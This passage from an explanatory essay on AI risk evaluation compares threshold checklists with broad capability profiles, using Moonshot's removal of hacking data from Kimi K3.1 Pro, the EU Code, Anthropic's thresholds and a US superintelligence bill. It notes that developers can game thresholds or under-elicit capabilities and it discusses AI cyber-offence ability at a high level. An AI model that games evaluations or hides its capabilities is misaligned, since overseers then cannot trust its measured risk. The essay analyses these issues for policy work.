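| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Without the removal, the score would have been 57 points higher than K3's. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Even that small effect is uncertain. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks if the test has 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21 such as 42. If it has 21, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, and two equally able models could easily differ by that much. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released model is much too large to explain this way. Differences also look small when scores are near the top of a scale. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so the removal may have had a larger effect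 than the drop in score suggests.

Hacking seems to rely mostly on general ability. To exploit a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it will behave, write a program and work out why the first version failed. A model that gets better at all of this through ordinary coding practice will also get better at writing exploits, even if its training includes none. If so, an evaluator could have predicted much of the rise from a profile of general abilities, and a rule that bans one named skill would be hard to satisfy without making the model worse at programming.

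Several other explanations could account for some or all of the result:

- K3.1 Pro started from K3, which already solved a third of the tasks. It probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training.
- The removal may have been incomplete. There is no clean boundary between security material and ordinary debugging, since an explanation of how to fix a memory error also tells the reader what an attacker could do with it.
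- The hint and the source code may have done some of the specialist's work. The removal might have hurt more on a test in which the agent had to find the flaws itself.
- K3 may be a misleading starting point. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could explain why K3 was so weak at exploits. If K3 learned from models that refuse to help with hacking, it could have picked up general skill without the hacking skill that usually accompanies it. Part of the later rise would then be catching up.

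One pair of models can't separate these explanations, so Moonshot could train several versions with the security material, several without it, and others with an equal amount of unrelated material removed as a control. It could then test them all on more than one kind of attack.

Independent tests confirm that the released model is good at hacking. On the 32-step simulated attack, NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that K3.1 Pro matched a June 2026 Anthropic model on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model could complete the hardest network. These tests don't show where K3.1 Pro's ability came from.

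A checklist's verdict on Moonshot's effort would depend on its threshold. At 50%, the removal would appear to have achieved nothing, because the model gets a "yes" either way, while at 85% it would appear to have worked perfectly, because it changed a "yes" to a "no". On a 21-task test, that change would depend on two tasks, and a developer who knew the threshold in advance would have a strong incentive to aim just below it.

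Moonshot used a relative rule instead of either kind of threshold. It aims not to release open weights that advance the most extreme hacking ability available anywhere, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), and says that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. A relative rule adapts as models improve, but it also permits an unlimited rise in hacking ability as long as another developer reaches each new level first. The rule also compares only abilities, not access, although anyone with enough computing power can train K3.1 Pro on the material that Moonshot removed.

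The case also supports checklists. Moonshot knew about the problem because it had a separate test for writing exploits and repeated it as training went on. A profile that covered only general abilities would have shown improvement but not this problem.

### What checklists do better

Laws need to state clearly what they forbid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations. Someone who risks prison should be able to find out beforehand what is illegal, and "an unfavourable overall profile" would not tell them. Officials would also need a description of what to stop before they could apply the export controls China proposed in October 2026, which would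 ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software.

A fixed list also leaves less room for a developer to explain away a bad result. Suppose a company wants to show that its new model is no riskier than its old one. The new model scores 70 for hacking and 30 for persuasion, while the old one scores 50 for each. The verdict depends on the weights:

| Weight on hacking | Old model | New model | Apparent conclusion |
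|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 46 | The new model is safer |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | No difference |
| 60% | 50 | 54 | The new model is riskier |

All three sets of weights are defensible, and the company can choose among them after seeing the scores. If a regulator had set a limit of 60 on each ability beforehand, the new model would have exceeded the limit for hacking whatever the weights.

The same example shows how an average can hide a dangerous extreme. Both models have an equal-weight average of 50, although only one is a strong hacker. Prandi and colleagues' own summary has the same fault. They report 88.2% coverage for the risk of harmful manipulation, but they got that figure by adding up the questions on five items, mostly hallucination and bias, and counting a question more than once if it had several labels. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test manipulation itself.

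Checklists also take less work. In the opening example, the first tester ran Tern 200 times. The second ran it 2,000 times on the same problems, and still had the extra tasks and the trial with people to do. A regulator with a small staff might be able to check twenty models with a list or two with full profiles, and leaving eighteen models unchecked could easily matter more than the added detail about the other two.

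An outside auditor can also repeat a test that has a fixed pass mark and check whether the company reported the result honestly, and a buyer can compare two companies that answered the same question. The comparison is less useful in practice because companies that write their own lists set their own thresholds, so a "no" from one may not mean the same as a "no" from another.

A checklist also leaves room for discretion, because someone has to choose the items, the pass mark and the amount of elicitation. A company that wants a "no" can get one by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities. A threshold increases this temptation because a slightly lower score can be worth a lot of money. A profile spreads the reward for a low score over many numbers, so there is less to gain from manipulating any single one.

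### Rules that combine the two

The EU Code starts with a single threshold and then calls for a broader assessment. As Prandi and colleagues describe it, regulators typically decide whether a model carries systemic risk based on the amount of computing used to train it. This test is crude, but a developer can apply it without running the model. Developers whose models exceed the threshold then have to consider three kinds of property: capabilities, propensities, and "affordances", which are features of the setting where people use a model that make certain outcomes easier. The assessment continues after release, with monitoring and reports of serious incidents.

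The Code names four broad risks (cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) but gives no formal rule that connects them to the items on its list. Prandi and colleagues had to draw the connections themselves. For cyber offence, they combined hacking ability, tool use, autonomy, and tendencies towards lawlessness and power-seeking. Another team could reasonably have included long-horizon planning or deception. Without a rule, developers can consider combinations that regulators didn't foresee, but two honest developers could also assess similar models and reach different conclusions.

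Unlike the 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities, the list includes unreliable performance as a propensity to evaluate. But it presents unreliability only as a fault. When an attacker can't check the intermediate steps, a more reliable model is more dangerous, so improving reliability can make another risk on the same list worse.

Anthropic keeps thresholds but uses more than one. For chemical and biological weapons, it has a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

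Two thresholds divide models into three groups, and the company can apply stricter safeguards to each group than to the one below. This loses less information than a single threshold would. But a model just above the lower threshold gets the same label as one just below the higher threshold, and if a developer reports only the label, outsiders can't tell when a model is close to the next threshold. Publishing the test scores with the label would easily fix this. The levels also refer to what a person could achieve with the model's help, so anyone applying them has to consider the actor and the existing alternatives, as in a misuse analysis.

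The US bill mixes the two approaches inside its definitions. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, a system counts as superintelligent in either of two cases:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

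The test in the first case is of breadth, so the result depends on how the tester groups the tasks, as it did for Tern. A court would need to know which grouping to use and decide which humans to compare the system with. Small changes in wording also matter. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the definition as covering systems that exceed human ability, while the summary also includes those that only match it.

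The words about easy modification are sensible because, without them, a developer could comply by removing a tool from the scaffold or training the model to refuse, and a user could undo either change in an afternoon. But evaluators have no agreed measure of "easily", which could mean one new prompt or a month of further training.

The bill would also outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, which makes it partly a checklist. The list is easier to enforce than the definition of superintelligence and is meant to stop development before a system becomes too dangerous to test. But a trait can appear in systems that are nowhere near superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits. Supporters can answer that a precursor is supposed to come early. The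 disagreement is about how well a trait in today's systems predicts later superintelligence, and neither a list nor a profile can show that until somebody has followed systems over time.

Under the bill, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. The Kimi case suggests that this could be difficult. The agency might have a company remove hacking material from a model's training data, add refusals and block suspicious accounts, and still find the underlying ability largely intact.

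Congress probably won't settle these questions soon. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass, since the Republican majority has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### From a profile to a decision

An evaluator can keep the whole profile and still arrive at a definite answer by sorting its properties into two groups. Some have hard limits, which no benefit can outweigh. The rest can compensate for one another. The rule has two steps:

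1. Reject any option for which U > L on any property with a hard limit.
2. Among the remaining options, choose the one with the highest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here L is the limit and U is the upper end of the plausible range for the property, so a developer can't pass just because there is little evidence. Each s is a score on a property that allows trade-offs, and each w is its weight. If the scores are already in dollars, the second step subtracts costs from benefits.

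Suppose a company gives a model to 50 determined amateurs and asks them to carry out a harmless imitation of a catastrophic attack. None succeeds. By the 3/n rule, their true success rate could still be as high as 6%, which is above the hard limit of 2%. The company estimates that refusals would stop 75% of such people, and that refusals and monitoring together would stop 90%.

| Way of releasing the model | Highest plausible success rate | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost of ordinary misuse | Net benefit |
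|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 6% | $60 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| Hosted, with refusals | 1.5% | $45 million | $12 million | $33 million |
| Hosted, with refusals and monitoring | 0.6% | $40 million | $4 million | $36 million |

If the company considered only net benefit, it would publish the weights. The hard limit rules that out, so it chooses the monitored service, which has the higher net benefit of the two remaining options. It can still make the case for open weights by gathering more evidence. If 150 amateurs tried the attack and none succeeded, the highest plausible success rate would fall to 2%, which is within the limit.

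The limit affects this result more than any dollar figure does. A limit of 7% would have allowed open weights from the start. The company should therefore set the limit before seeing the test results and explain how it chose the number.

Hard limits make sense for harms that nobody can reverse or compensate for, such as mass deaths. Speed, price and most kinds of accuracy can be traded off against each other. Some properties need a hard limit in one job but not in another. A shop can weigh its refund system's occasional mistakes against the money the system saves, but a hospital should set a hard limit on how often an agent gives a patient the wrong dose.

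A few hard limits on the most serious outcomes, each with a large and careful test behind it, are likely to work better than a limit for everything that sounds alarming. Suppose a regulator set a limit for each of the 13 capabilities in the EU Code, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. If the errors were independent, a harmless model would fail at least one test 49% of the time. The regulator could demand stronger evidence before flagging a model, but would then miss more of the dangerous ones.

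A rule can also take combinations of abilities into account by limiting a calculated outcome instead of a single ability. A regulator could cap the chance of completing the three-step attack at 20%, which would allow System E, at 18%, and stop System F, at 73%. A cap of 100 successful attacks a year would do the opposite, because System E leads to 180 and System F to 73. The first cap suits an attack so destructive that one success would be a disaster, and the second suits ordinary crime, where the total matters most.
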